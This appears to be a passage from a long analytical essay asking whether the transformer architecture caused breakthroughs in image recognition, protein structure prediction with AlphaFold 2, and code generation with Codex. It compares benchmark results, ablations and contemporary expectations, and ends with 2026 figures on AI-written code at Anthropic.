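| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| 303 million (JFT) | 84.15% | 87.12% |

A bigger network that does worse on new pictures is usually overfitting, meaning it has learned peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. To separate the effect of the number of photographs from other differences between the collections, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random samples of JFT. With 9 million photographs, one of their small transformers did much worse than a ResNet-50 that required similar computation, but with 90 million or more it did better.

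Unlike a convolutional network, a transformer does not assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, so it has to learn from its training pictures which patches to combine. When there are few pictures, many patterns of attention fit them about equally well, and most of those patterns fail on new photographs. Hundreds of millions of examples rule out most of the bad patterns. With that much data, the convolutional network's assumption becomes a limitation, because its first layers cannot connect two distant parts of a picture even where that would help.

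Measurements of the trained transformers fit this explanation. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, which no small filter can do. Others attended only to nearby patches. These local heads were less pronounced in the hybrids, where a ResNet had already processed the image locally. The transformer had apparently learned something like convolution where it was useful, and other patterns elsewhere. This doesn't prove that the long-range heads caused the higher scores, since the team did not report testing the models without them.

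Other researchers tried to get both benefits. *ConViT* (2021) used the Lausanne result to start most of a transformer's attention layers as convolutions, which training could then change.

### Was the architecture decisive?

By 2021, many vision researchers believed that transformers were better than convolutional networks when data was plentiful. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, tested this by changing a ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled a transformer in everything except attention. They compared it with the smallest Swin Transformer, which applies attention within local windows and reached 81.3% accuracy. Every network in this comparison was trained only on ImageNet.

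| State of the convolutional network | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
| Trained with the methods used for vision transformers | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed, and input cut into patches | 79.5% |
| Filters that process each channel separately, and wider layers | 80.5% |
| Rearranged blocks with larger, 7 × 7 filters | 80.6% |
| Fewer fixed functions, and fewer, simpler rescaling steps | 81.5% |
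| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0% |

The finished network, ConvNeXt, beat the Swin Transformer without using attention. Better training accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, before any changes to the architecture. Larger versions matched or beat Swin Transformers of similar size after training on 14 million photographs, and the best reached 87.8% accuracy. A variant with the same shape as ViT, the original image transformer, scored 82.0%, against 81.8% for ViT-Base.

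That figure for ViT-Base also weakens the claim that transformers need enormous datasets. In 2020 the same design scored 77.9% after training on ImageNet alone, and better training methods later added almost 4 points without extra photographs. However, Liu and colleagues took all their changes from vision transformers. Convolutional researchers had studied each change separately, but it took competition from transformers for someone to combine them.

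Swin is evidence that convolution's assumptions were still useful. Patches reduce the computation attention needs, but finding small objects requires large images, and a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image still has 4,096 patches and 16.8 million pairs of patches. Swin therefore returned to local neighbourhoods, which Liu and colleagues describe as bringing back convolution in a more complicated form.

ConvNeXt left open whether convolutional networks could match transformers when trained on billions of photographs. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images. NFNets are purely convolutional networks that date from about the same time as the first vision transformers, and the researchers did not change their design. Their best network scored 90.4% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours of training on Google's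 TPU v4 chips. They estimated that vision transformers with published scores of 90.2% and 90.3% would have taken 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same chips, and one with 90.45% about 280,000.

This comparison is less controlled than the 2020 study. The transformers had learned from a different version of the image collection, with about 3 billion pictures, and the Google DeepMind team had optimised NFNets for the TPU v4 and reported that they did less well on other chips. But a transformer that was inherently two to four times as efficient as any convolutional network should still have shown a clear advantage. Smith and colleagues point out that many papers compare transformers with the original ResNet, which was a weak baseline by then. The efficiency advantage found in 2020 is probably real relative to ResNets, but it doesn't measure what attention can do that convolution cannot.

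### Images and text in one sequence

As Smith and colleagues themselves mention, the transformer can use similar components for different kinds of data, a practical advantage that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. Once a patch is a vector, a transformer can process it in the same sequence as word vectors, and a word can attend to a patch just as it attends to another word. Developers can also reuse the software they wrote for language.

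In 2018, Parmar and colleagues, who included some of the transformer's inventors, listed generating pictures from written descriptions and editing them through language among their next goals. Smith and colleagues' argument for shared components is one of convenience. Developers can also combine a language model with convolutional vision, since the hybrids of 2020 had already shown that a transformer can take its input from a convolutional network. Smith and colleagues also do not measure how much the shared components save.

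The transfer improved the record for labelling photographs only very slightly. It needed much less computation than ResNets, though better convolutional networks later matched that saving. The transfer was also gradual. Just over three years passed between Kaiser's remark that pure attention didn't work on images and the paper that showed it could, and researchers published partial successes in between. *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021) describes the Lausanne network as a prototype and large-scale training as the 2020 team's main addition. Anyone who read these papers as they appeared could have seen that attention was getting closer to convolution's results, but would have found it much harder to predict that coarse patches and 300 million photographs would be enough to close the gap.

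## Did the transformer cause AlphaFold 2's leap in protein structure prediction?

Convolutional networks moved from photographs into biology before transformers challenged them on photographs. From 2016, researchers used convolutional networks to predict the shapes of proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat every rival by a margin the field had never seen. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Attention contributed to its success, but later experiments suggest that much of the gain came from other parts of the design.

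### The folding problem and its blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most chains fold into a specific three-dimensional shape. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed in a refolding experiment that, with some exceptions, the sequence of amino acids determines this shape, so a computer should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take years. According to the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues), experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while billions of sequences were known.

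One approach is to simulate the forces between a protein's atoms. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, report that such simulations could fold only small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. Most recent progress has come from statistics and machine learning, and researchers measure it in a contest held every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers collect structures that laboratories have just solved but not yet published. Competitors receive the sequences and typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Nobody can train a network on the answers, so CASP is a better test than most in machine learning. In its hardest category, free modelling, the proteins have no detectable relatives among the known structures.

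The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and count how many amino acids end up close to their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 40% of a chain is within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of it within 8 Å, the score is 70.

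The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi gives a rough guide to these scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score around 20. At about 50, the predicted chain follows roughly the right path, and at about 70 its overall shape is accurate. A score above 90 also requires accurate details, including the side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain. Above 95, the prediction is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

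### Clues from related proteins

The most useful evidence about a protein's shape comes from related proteins in other organisms. Carlos Outeiral (2021), in *AlphaFold 2 is here*, explains why with a hypothetical pair of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. The one at position 30 has a negative charge, the one at position 150 has a positive charge, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes position 30 positive, the two repel each other, and the protein may not fold properly unless position 150 becomes negative. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

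To find such pairs, a program searches databases for related sequences and lists them one under another in a multiple sequence alignment, so that matching positions form columns. If columns 30 and 150 vary together across many species, the two positions probably touch. Researchers had tried to predict contacts this way since the 1990s, but it didn't work well until better statistical methods arrived in the early 2010s.

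### Image-recognition networks came first

For a protein of 200 amino acids, the statistics fill a table of 200 rows and 200 columns. The cell in row 30 and column 150 shows how strongly those two positions change together. The desired output, a contact map, has the same form and marks which pairs lie within about 8 Å of each other. Both tables resemble greyscale pictures in which contacts form patterns. Two stretches of chain lying side by side, for example, produce a diagonal line, which a convolutional filter can detect much as it detects an edge in a photograph.

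Jinbo Xu's group applied a ResNet to this problem in 2016, about a year after the design appeared in image recognition. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi (2018) called theirs the first major version of the approach. He later described it as the closest the field had come to an "ImageNet moment", meaning the 2012 result that convinced vision researchers of deep learning. It was an architecture transfer in the strict sense, since the group took a network design from image recognition and trained it on protein data.

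DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018. Its system, now usually called AlphaFold 1, was also a ResNet. It estimated how likely each possible distance was between each pair of amino acids, rather than just whether the pair touched. The team turned these probabilities into a smooth function that gave likelier shapes lower values, and a standard optimisation program adjusted the shape step by step to reduce that value. Xu had independently begun predicting distances and published the idea a few weeks before the CASP results.

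AlphaFold 1 won by an unusual margin. AlQuraishi estimated the improvement at about 1.8 times the average for the contests of 2012 to 2016. He attributed roughly half of AlphaFold's gain to a few simple ideas and half to the engineering of the network. Scores had hardly moved in the ten years before 2012, so the multiple would be higher if the average included those years.

AlQuraishi's entry that year borrowed the LSTM, then the leading architecture for sequences, and placed poorly. He blamed technical problems with the submission and his model's limited use of evolutionary evidence, which was becoming more valuable. AlQuraishi (2021) points out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that LSTMs also have trouble connecting distant parts of a chain.

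### The 2020 result and what one specialist had expected

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all categories. It gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas AlphaFold 1 had been best for about a third. Its typical error in the position of the main chain was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. In free modelling, the best median score rose from about 40 in 2016 to 58.9 in 2018 and 87 in 2020, even though the organisers rated the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few contests. Only five of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored below 70, and three of those were for proteins that were parts of larger complexes, which the system had not been designed to handle.

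AlQuraishi was one of the few specialists who wrote down an expectation beforehand. In his 2018 post, he extended the recent trend, including AlphaFold 1's contribution, and suggested that the problem of overall shape might be solved "in two CASPs, i.e. four years", at an average score of around 85. But he saw no real reason for the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. He also thought that some colleagues had become too optimistic, since DeepMind's engineering skill might not produce a second jump of the same kind. AlphaFold 2 reached the score he had projected for 2022 in 2020, two years ahead of an extrapolation he already considered generous.

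After the contest, he said he had also expected scores above 90 for most targets to come no earlier than the late 2020s, but he had not written this down beforehand. He was admitting an error, whereas recollections of this kind are often flattering. Some readers had quoted the 2018 post as a correct prediction, and he replied that it "most certainly" was not. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80. He wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance in his lifetime.

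The claim that protein structure prediction was "solved" referred to single protein chains, and AlphaFold 2 still needed related sequences. It also predicts only a protein's final shape, not how the protein folds into it.

### Attention over an alignment

AlphaFold 2 is a new design rather than an improved AlphaFold 1. It uses two tables. The first is the alignment, which has a row for every related sequence and a column for every position. The second has a cell for every pair of positions, which stores information about where the two lie relative to each other. Every cell in both tables holds a vector, just as a transformer represents each token as a vector. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, repeatedly updates both tables.

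To limit computation, the Evoformer applies attention along one row of the alignment at a time, comparing positions within a sequence, and then down one column at a time, comparing sequences at the same position. For 100 sequences of 200 amino acids, this takes 4 million comparisons for the rows and 2 million for the columns. Comparing each of the 20,000 cells with every other would take 400 million.

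The row step also uses what the network has worked out so far about the protein's shape. To the usual match between a query and a key, it adds a number b computed from the pair table:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ

If the pair table indicates that positions 30 and 150 are close, b can raise the weight between them. Information also flows from the alignment to the pair table. For each pair of positions, the network multiplies their alignment entries sequence by sequence and combines the products, which lets it detect columns that vary together. Earlier programs calculated such statistics once, before the neural network started. AlphaFold 2 works from the alignment itself and can return to it in every block with a better estimate of the shape.

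Bouatta and colleagues give the best theoretical reason why attention should help predict protein structure. Amino acids at opposite ends of a chain may touch once the protein folds, and attention can connect them in one step, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers. AlphaFold 1 used filters with gaps to reach further, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

### Triangles, floating pieces and repeated passes

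Other parts of the design have no counterpart in a language model. The distances between three points have to be compatible. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. Earlier networks predicted each distance more or less separately and often produced sets that no real object could satisfy. The Evoformer updates the cell for positions i and j using the cells that link each of them to a third position k:

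update(i, j) = Σₖ a(i, k) ⊙ b(j, k)

Here a and b are vectors that the network computes from the pair table, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and the sum runs over all positions k. This operation, the triangular multiplicative update, uses no attention. A second operation, triangular attention, also works on groups of three positions but computes attention weights. Both operations make the relevant information easy to combine without forcing the network to obey the triangle rule. AlQuraishi considers this a good general way to build scientific knowledge into a network.

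The structure module then converts the tables into a 3D structure. It treats each amino acid as a rigid triangle of atoms that can move independently, and starts with all the triangles at the same point. It then shifts and rotates each triangle over several rounds. It uses invariant point attention, in which two amino acids attend to each other less if certain points attached to them are far apart. Distances stay the same when the whole protein rotates, so the network doesn't have to learn every orientation separately.

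Once the network has produced a shape, it feeds its results back into the Evoformer and repeats the process up to three more times. The team called this recycling.

During training, the team also hid some amino acids in the alignment and made the network guess them, an exercise borrowed from the language model BERT. They used self-distillation as well. A first network predicted the structures of about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, and the team kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network on a mixture of these predictions and laboratory structures, with predictions making up three quarters of the examples.

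The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, had only about 175,000 entries. Jumper and colleagues built physical and geometric assumptions into AlphaFold 2 and credit those assumptions with helping it learn from so little data. The transformer had moved into vision in nearly the opposite way, with huge collections of photographs making up for its lack of built-in assumptions.

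### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes part of a system to see how much worse it performs. Jumper and colleagues concluded from their ablations that "a variety of different mechanisms" contribute to the accuracy. They also compared the pair table's two triangular operations, attention and the multiplicative update, which they had first developed as a replacement for attention that needed less computation. Networks with either operation alone produced highly accurate structures, and networks with both were more accurate still. At least in this part of the network, attention was helpful but not essential.

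Invariant point attention had attracted a lot of interest before the paper appeared. Removing it made almost no difference, which AlQuraishi called shocking. Removing it together with recycling reduced accuracy considerably, so each can apparently make up for the loss of the other. The effect of removing recycling alone is less clear. AlQuraishi read the paper's chart as showing hardly any loss, but a commenter on his post said accuracy dropped a lot. Jumper and colleagues write that recycling "contributes markedly".

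In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) loaded AlphaFold 2's trained weights into OpenFold, an open copy of the system, and skipped one operation at a time in all 48 blocks. They measured the effect on predictions for 154 proteins with the TM-score, which compares overall shapes on a scale from 0 to 1.

Attention down the columns of the alignment mattered more than the other attention steps. When all other attention in the Evoformer was skipped, the median loss was just 0.09. Skipping triangular attention did little damage. The biggest losses came from skipping the small ordinary networks that process each cell separately, with a loss of 0.77 for those in the pair table and 0.83 for those in the alignment.

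These numbers show what a trained network has come to depend on, which may differ from what a new network would need. For example, column attention looked critical in this test, but the later AlphaFold 3 does without it, as the blog post *Architectural highlights of AlphaFold3* explains.

Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, avoided this difficulty by training new networks. They started from Boltz-1, an open system modelled on AlphaFold 3, and removed all attention from its main stack of layers, leaving only the multiplicative update and the small ordinary networks. On 533 test structures, the largest version matched the original design, with an average accuracy of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and took 34% less time to train. They also tried a main stack with ordinary attention along the sequence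 and no updates to the pair table, which did worse at every size for the same training time.

This is the strongest evidence against giving attention most of the credit. But the attention-free version still relied on a transformer to produce the final coordinates, and it belongs to a later generation of systems that process the alignment differently. None of these experiments trained AlphaFold 2 with convolutions in place of attention and everything else unchanged, so attention's share of the credit can't be quantified.

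### RoseTTAFold, a partial copy

DeepMind presented only an outline of AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 conference, and AlQuraishi complained that the talk contained almost no detail. A group led from the University of Washington tried to rebuild the system anyway. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five advances that they took from the talk:

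- working from the alignment itself instead of statistics computed from it
- attention in place of convolutions
- a continual exchange between the alignment and the table of distances
- a transformer that adjusts the positions of atoms directly
- training the whole system at once on the final shape

They tried different combinations of these and called the result RoseTTAFold. By May 2021 it was making blind predictions on newly solved structures, and its paper appeared on the same day in July as AlphaFold 2's. On the 2020 contest targets, it clearly beat the group's own earlier entry and every other system except AlphaFold 2.

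So a broad description was enough for the group to overtake the rest of the field within months. Attention was part of that description, but the group changed several things at once. In one comparison, a version that also processed three-dimensional coordinates throughout was more accurate than one limited to sequences and distances. Both used similar attention and the same training data, so that gain came from something else. RoseTTAFold remained less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggested that their limited hardware, a different design or the greater computation DeepMind used for each prediction might explain the gap.

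### Data, computing and the team

Data made AlphaFold 2 possible, but it does not easily explain why DeepMind won. The laboratory structures were public, and several competitors used the same collection of about 2.2 billion protein sequences. Accuracy did depend on the sequences. When Jumper and colleagues left out two databases drawn largely from DNA in soil, seawater and other environments, the average score fell by 6.1 points, though leaving out either one alone lowered it by less than a point. Accuracy also drops sharply when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

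The final training run was fairly modest. It used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about eleven days, or roughly 1,400 core-days for one network, compared with 2,500 for the largest image transformer of 2020. Many of the individual predictions for the contest also took hours or days of computation, but DeepMind later found that averaging over repeated runs, which made the network eight times slower, had brought little or no benefit.

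Outsiders can't see how many designs the team tried and discarded. Outeiral, then a doctoral student in the field, was disappointed to find no deep new insight about proteins in the paper. He argued that AlphaFold 2's many small details must have come from long trial and error, which no academic group could have afforded. AlQuraishi saw more originality in the paper, enough for six or seven good ones, but he also singled out software engineering as the part universities would find hardest to match. He estimated that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to reach the same result.

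RoseTTAFold is weaker evidence against that estimate than it seems, because its developers knew that a solution existed and roughly what it looked like. Before the contest, researchers did not know which of many possible directions was worth years of work.

### A plain transformer, with help from AlphaFold 2

The most direct test of the transformer on its own came five years later with Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It is built from general-purpose transformer layers, without alignments, pair tables or triangular updates. The system starts from atoms at random positions and moves them step by step into a shape, using a technique closely related to diffusion.

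They compared it with earlier systems on 70 chains from the 2020 contest and on 183 from CAMEO, a continuous blind test on newly released structures. The scores are median GDT_TS. AlphaFold 2 scores lower on the 70 contest chains than it did in the contest, but the contest covered more targets and scored large proteins in separate parts.

| System | Evolutionary information | 2020 contest chains | CAMEO chains |
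|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Alignment | 57.2 | 77.5 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Alignment | 82.4 | 90.4 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | 85.5 | 90.3 |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | 71.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | Protein language model | 70.3 | 86.7 |

RoseTTAFold and its successor both use attention, but their scores on the contest chains are 25 points apart. According to SBGrid's software catalogue entry, *RoseTTAFold2*, the newer version extended the three-track design and added AlphaFold 2's way of measuring errors, recycling during training, and a training set of AlphaFold 2's predictions. The table can't separate the effects of these changes, but it shows how much a system that already had attention could still gain from AlphaFold 2's other techniques.

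*Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, a blog post, describes SimpleFold as "a little less accurate" than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. "A little" is fair for the CAMEO chains, where the difference is under 4 points, but on the harder contest chains it is 15. SimpleFold, a plain transformer, did about as well as ESMFold, which keeps a pair table and triangular updates. Both get their evolutionary information from a language model trained on protein sequences, rather than from an alignment. The two systems differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a plain transformer can learn much of what the special geometric operations provide.

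To do so, SimpleFold needed far more structures than laboratories had measured. The largest version trained on about 8.7 million, of which only some 160,000, less than 2%, came from experiments. Another 270,000 were AlphaFold predictions for well-studied proteins. Nearly all the rest came from a collection combining AlphaFold's public database with predictions by ESMFold. Wang and colleagues used only the experimental structures and the 270,000 AlphaFold predictions for the final stage of training.

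SimpleFold repeats the pattern from image recognition, in which a transformer with few built-in assumptions became competitive once it had millions of examples. Millions of example protein structures did not exist in 2020, and a system with built-in geometry had to produce many of them first.

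## Did anyone expect language models to write code?

The transformer needed much less adaptation for programming than for photographs or proteins. For photographs, researchers had to cut the input into patches, and for proteins, DeepMind added tables of amino-acid pairs. Program code is already text, so a language model can process it as a sequence of tokens and predict the next one, just as it does with English. OpenAI therefore kept the architecture and the training task and changed little except the data.

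Predicting the next token can amount to programming because of how people write software. Programmers often begin a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) with a short description in plain English of what it does, called a docstring in Python, and put the code directly below. A model that accurately predicts what follows a docstring therefore writes the function.

### Early code completion

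Hindle and colleagues (2012) gave an early reason to think language models might be able to write code. They conjectured that most software is repetitive and predictable, like everyday speech, because people write it at work under ordinary constraints. They tested this with an n-gram model, which predicts a word from how often it has followed the previous few words in a collection of text, and found that code was even more repetitive than natural language. They also used the model to build a simple tool that suggests how to continue a line of Java, and it improved on the one in Eclipse, a popular program for writing software.

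By 2019 programmers were using neural networks for the same job. In *Pythia* (2019), Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues described a Microsoft system that ranks suggestions for the next command. They trained it on syntax trees, diagrams of a program's grammatical structure, so it still depended on a representation designed for code. Deep TabNine, released in July 2019, was closer to a plain language model. Its developers started from GPT-2 and trained on about two million files from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Synced (2019) reported that it could work out function names and parameters from descriptions in ordinary language. The developers said this was because modelling code "requires understanding English in some unexpected ways" (quoted on GPT-3 Demo's *Tabnine* page).

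In a July 18, 2019 tweet quoted by Packt Hub, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy discussed using language models to autocomplete code. He had tried something similar years earlier with a recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time, and had not found it very useful. With GPT-2 and more effort, he wrote, "this may start to work quite well". He was right, but autocompletion saves typing after the programmer has already decided what to do. Writing a whole function from a description also requires choosing a method.

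### GPT-3's unplanned ability

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and began giving selected outsiders access that summer. They soon found it could write code. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) described how the web developer Sharif Shameem got it to lay out web pages from requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game Doom, called the discovery "almost accidental" and said it gave him "a slight shiver".

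*Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (The New York Times, 2020) reports that GPT-3's ability to write code surprised even its designers. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on a capability that "no one thought possible", but he meant learning a task from a few examples, and writing code was only one such task.

The best evidence from inside OpenAI is *Transformers in Language*, a Stanford CS25 lecture by Mark Chen, who had led the work on image GPT and then on code. He recalled that the team had not trained GPT-3 on much code and might even have filtered some out, "and so we were surprised that there was this capability anyway". Enough programs had apparently remained in the internet text for GPT-3 to learn the basics of programming.

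Engineers at GitHub, who later turned OpenAI's models into a product, had considered general code generation and rejected it. Albert Ziegler recalled in an interview (GitHub, 2023) that someone would ask every six months or so whether to try it, and each time his colleagues decided it was "too difficult" for the models of the day. When his team first tested OpenAI's model on problems they had collected, it solved about half. Later versions solved more than 90%.

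Ziegler was speaking three years later on the blog of a company that sells the resulting tool, and a story about overcoming doubt helps advertise it. But he describes a specific judgement that his colleagues made repeatedly, which is more informative than general surprise. Few people seem to have recorded a forecast before 2020, except AI researchers answering surveys about when machines would write simple programs.

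### Codex and the HumanEval test

OpenAI then trained models specifically on code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues described these models, called Codex, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects in May 2020, filtered them to 159 gigabytes, and continued training GPT models of up to 12 billion weights on them. The GPT-3 paper also came out in May 2020, which suggests that OpenAI was pursuing the idea before most outsiders had tried GPT-3.

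"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" describes only one change, a small one, to adapt the model's input to code. Programmers indent lines with runs of spaces, which GPT-3's system for splitting text into tokens handled inefficiently. Adding special tokens for runs of different lengths cut the number of tokens by about 30%.

OpenAI started Codex from weights it had trained on ordinary language, but to the team's surprise, those weights did not improve the final result. Models that began from scratch took longer to train but did about as well, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. Codex's skill therefore depended mainly on the architecture, the training task and the new data, rather than on the transferred weights. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time, also gave the larger share of source code in the training data as one reason Codex beat GPT-3,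 as Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported.

To measure that skill, the team wrote a set of 164 Python problems called HumanEval. In each, the model gets the first line of a function and a docstring and has to write the rest. An average of 7.7 automated tests check each function, which counts as correct only if it passes them all. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones.

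Researchers tried scoring generated programs with BLEU, a measure of word overlap used to evaluate translations, but wrong programs often scored as high as correct ones. Changing a single symbol can break a program, while two correct programs may share hardly any text.

The problems vary a lot in difficulty. When asked to add 1 to every number in a list, the largest Codex model succeeded in 90% of its attempts. It succeeded in 17% when asked to add up the odd numbers in even positions, and in 0.5% when asked to undo a simple scrambling of letters. With one attempt per problem, it solved 28.8% of the 164 problems. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for about 70% (the abstract gives 70.2% and the table of results 72.3%).

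### How pass@k works

These scores are values of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all problems. The obvious way to measure it is to generate exactly k programs per problem and check whether any passes. But each problem then counts as simply solved or unsolved, so the score varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and calculated

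pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k programs that contain no correct program.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. For k = 1, the formula gives 0.3, the plain success rate. Treating 0.3 as the true chance of success and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.832, but the team showed that this shortcut is biased.

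A high pass@100 is less useful than it sounds, because someone still has to find the correct program among the hundred. A version called Codex-S, which the team trained further on self-contained functions that had passed tests, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. When the team picked the program with the highest average probability per token from the 100 attempts at each problem, without running any tests, 44.5% of the picks were correct.

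### From 0% to 28.8%

Chen and colleagues reported a score of 0% for GPT-3, but their main chart shows that they got it from a GPT model with 12 billion weights, the same size as the largest Codex. The full GPT-3 has 175 billion, which may help explain how outsiders could get working code from it despite the listed score. The zero may therefore exaggerate how sudden the leap to Codex was. GitHub's early result of about half is also hard to compare, since its engineers used different problems.

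GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two freely available language models from 2021, were trained on text that was 8% GitHub code.

| Model | Weights | Main training data | Solved with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | General text | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | Mixed text, 8% code | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Mixed text, 8% code | 11.6% |
| Codex | 12 million | Code | 2.0% |
| Codex | 85 million | Code | 8.2% |
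| Codex | 300 million | Code | 13.2% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | Code | 21.4% |
| Codex | 12 billion | Code | 28.8% |

Among the Codex models, the score rises steadily with size. The error in predicting the next token falls in proportion to N^(−0.13), where N is the number of weights, so a model ten times larger has an error about 26% lower. The gap between 0% and 28.8% comes from changing the training data while keeping the model size fixed. Models with some code in their training data scored in between. GPT-J did about as well as a Codex model with a twentieth as many weights.

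OpenAI introduced HumanEval in the same paper as Codex, so there were no scores from 2018 or 2019 to show a trend, and nobody can say how many years of earlier progress Codex's gain equalled. The best existing product to compare it with is the largest free version of Tabnine, which scored 2.6%. Codex solved eleven times as many problems, although Tabnine was designed to complete lines rather than write whole functions. Sarkar and colleagues (2022), who study tools for programmers, called large language models a "step-change" in code generation, but attributed it to innovations that had built up over years.

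Codex's advantage disappeared on APPS, a harder test that requires complete programs for problems in the style of coding contests. With one attempt, the largest Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems, compared with 3.9% for a GPT-Neo model that was less than a quarter of its size but had trained on APPS problems. Codex did worse than GPT-Neo on the interview-level problems, at 0.14% against 0.57%. Whether Codex looks like a jump therefore depends heavily on the test. There is also a wider dispute over whether pass-or-fail scores make steady progress look abrupt.

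Scores on HumanEval kept rising. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 47.0% for a later OpenAI model and 69.5% for Phind-CodeLlama, a model with 34 billion weights. Phind-CodeLlama matched in one attempt what the original Codex had achieved with 100 attempts about two years earlier.

### What programmers thought in 2021

Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had finished an introductory course to solve more of the problems than their largest Codex model, which had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code. They also found that each simple instruction they added to a task, such as "convert the string to lowercase" or "remove every third character", cut the model's success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can usually program ten.

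Outside programmers first used Codex through GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types. GitHub released it as a preview in June 2021. Some commentators predicted mass firings of developers. Hackaday (2021), a site for hardware and software enthusiasts, dismissed both the excitement and the gloom because Codex made many of the same mistakes as GPT-3. Jeremy Howard, whose earlier work on retraining language models had by his account helped inspire the first GPT, wrote in *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?* (2021) that he was "not yet convinced" it was a blessing. In *AI can now write its own computer code*, Metz (2021) reports that Tom Smith, an experienced programmer, gave Codex typical job-interview questions and found the speed of its answers "spooky to watch". After several weeks, Smith concluded that it did not threaten professional coders.

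These judgements show that experienced users in 2021 mostly expected an assistant for human programmers. But these users had already tried the tool, so we can't use their judgements to determine whether anyone foresaw it.

### Code written by AI in 2026

Five years later, AI writes nearly all the code at some of the companies that develop it. In a securities filing it made public in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude writes 90% of the company's code (LeMagIT, 2026). An amended version put Claude's share at more than 90% of code contributions in September (金融界, 2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer at Anthropic contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

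By February, Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code, and Boris Cherny, who leads its coding tool, said he had written none himself for more than two months. In June the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code going into its products, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). The three figures don't measure exactly the same thing, so it is uncertain whether the share rose. Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool and has a strong reason to use it heavily, so its share is probably well above that of an ordinary software company.

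Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer science professor who helped lead studies of AI coding tools, told Metz (2026) that the large gains in code output "came at a cost", including security holes that someone has to fix later.

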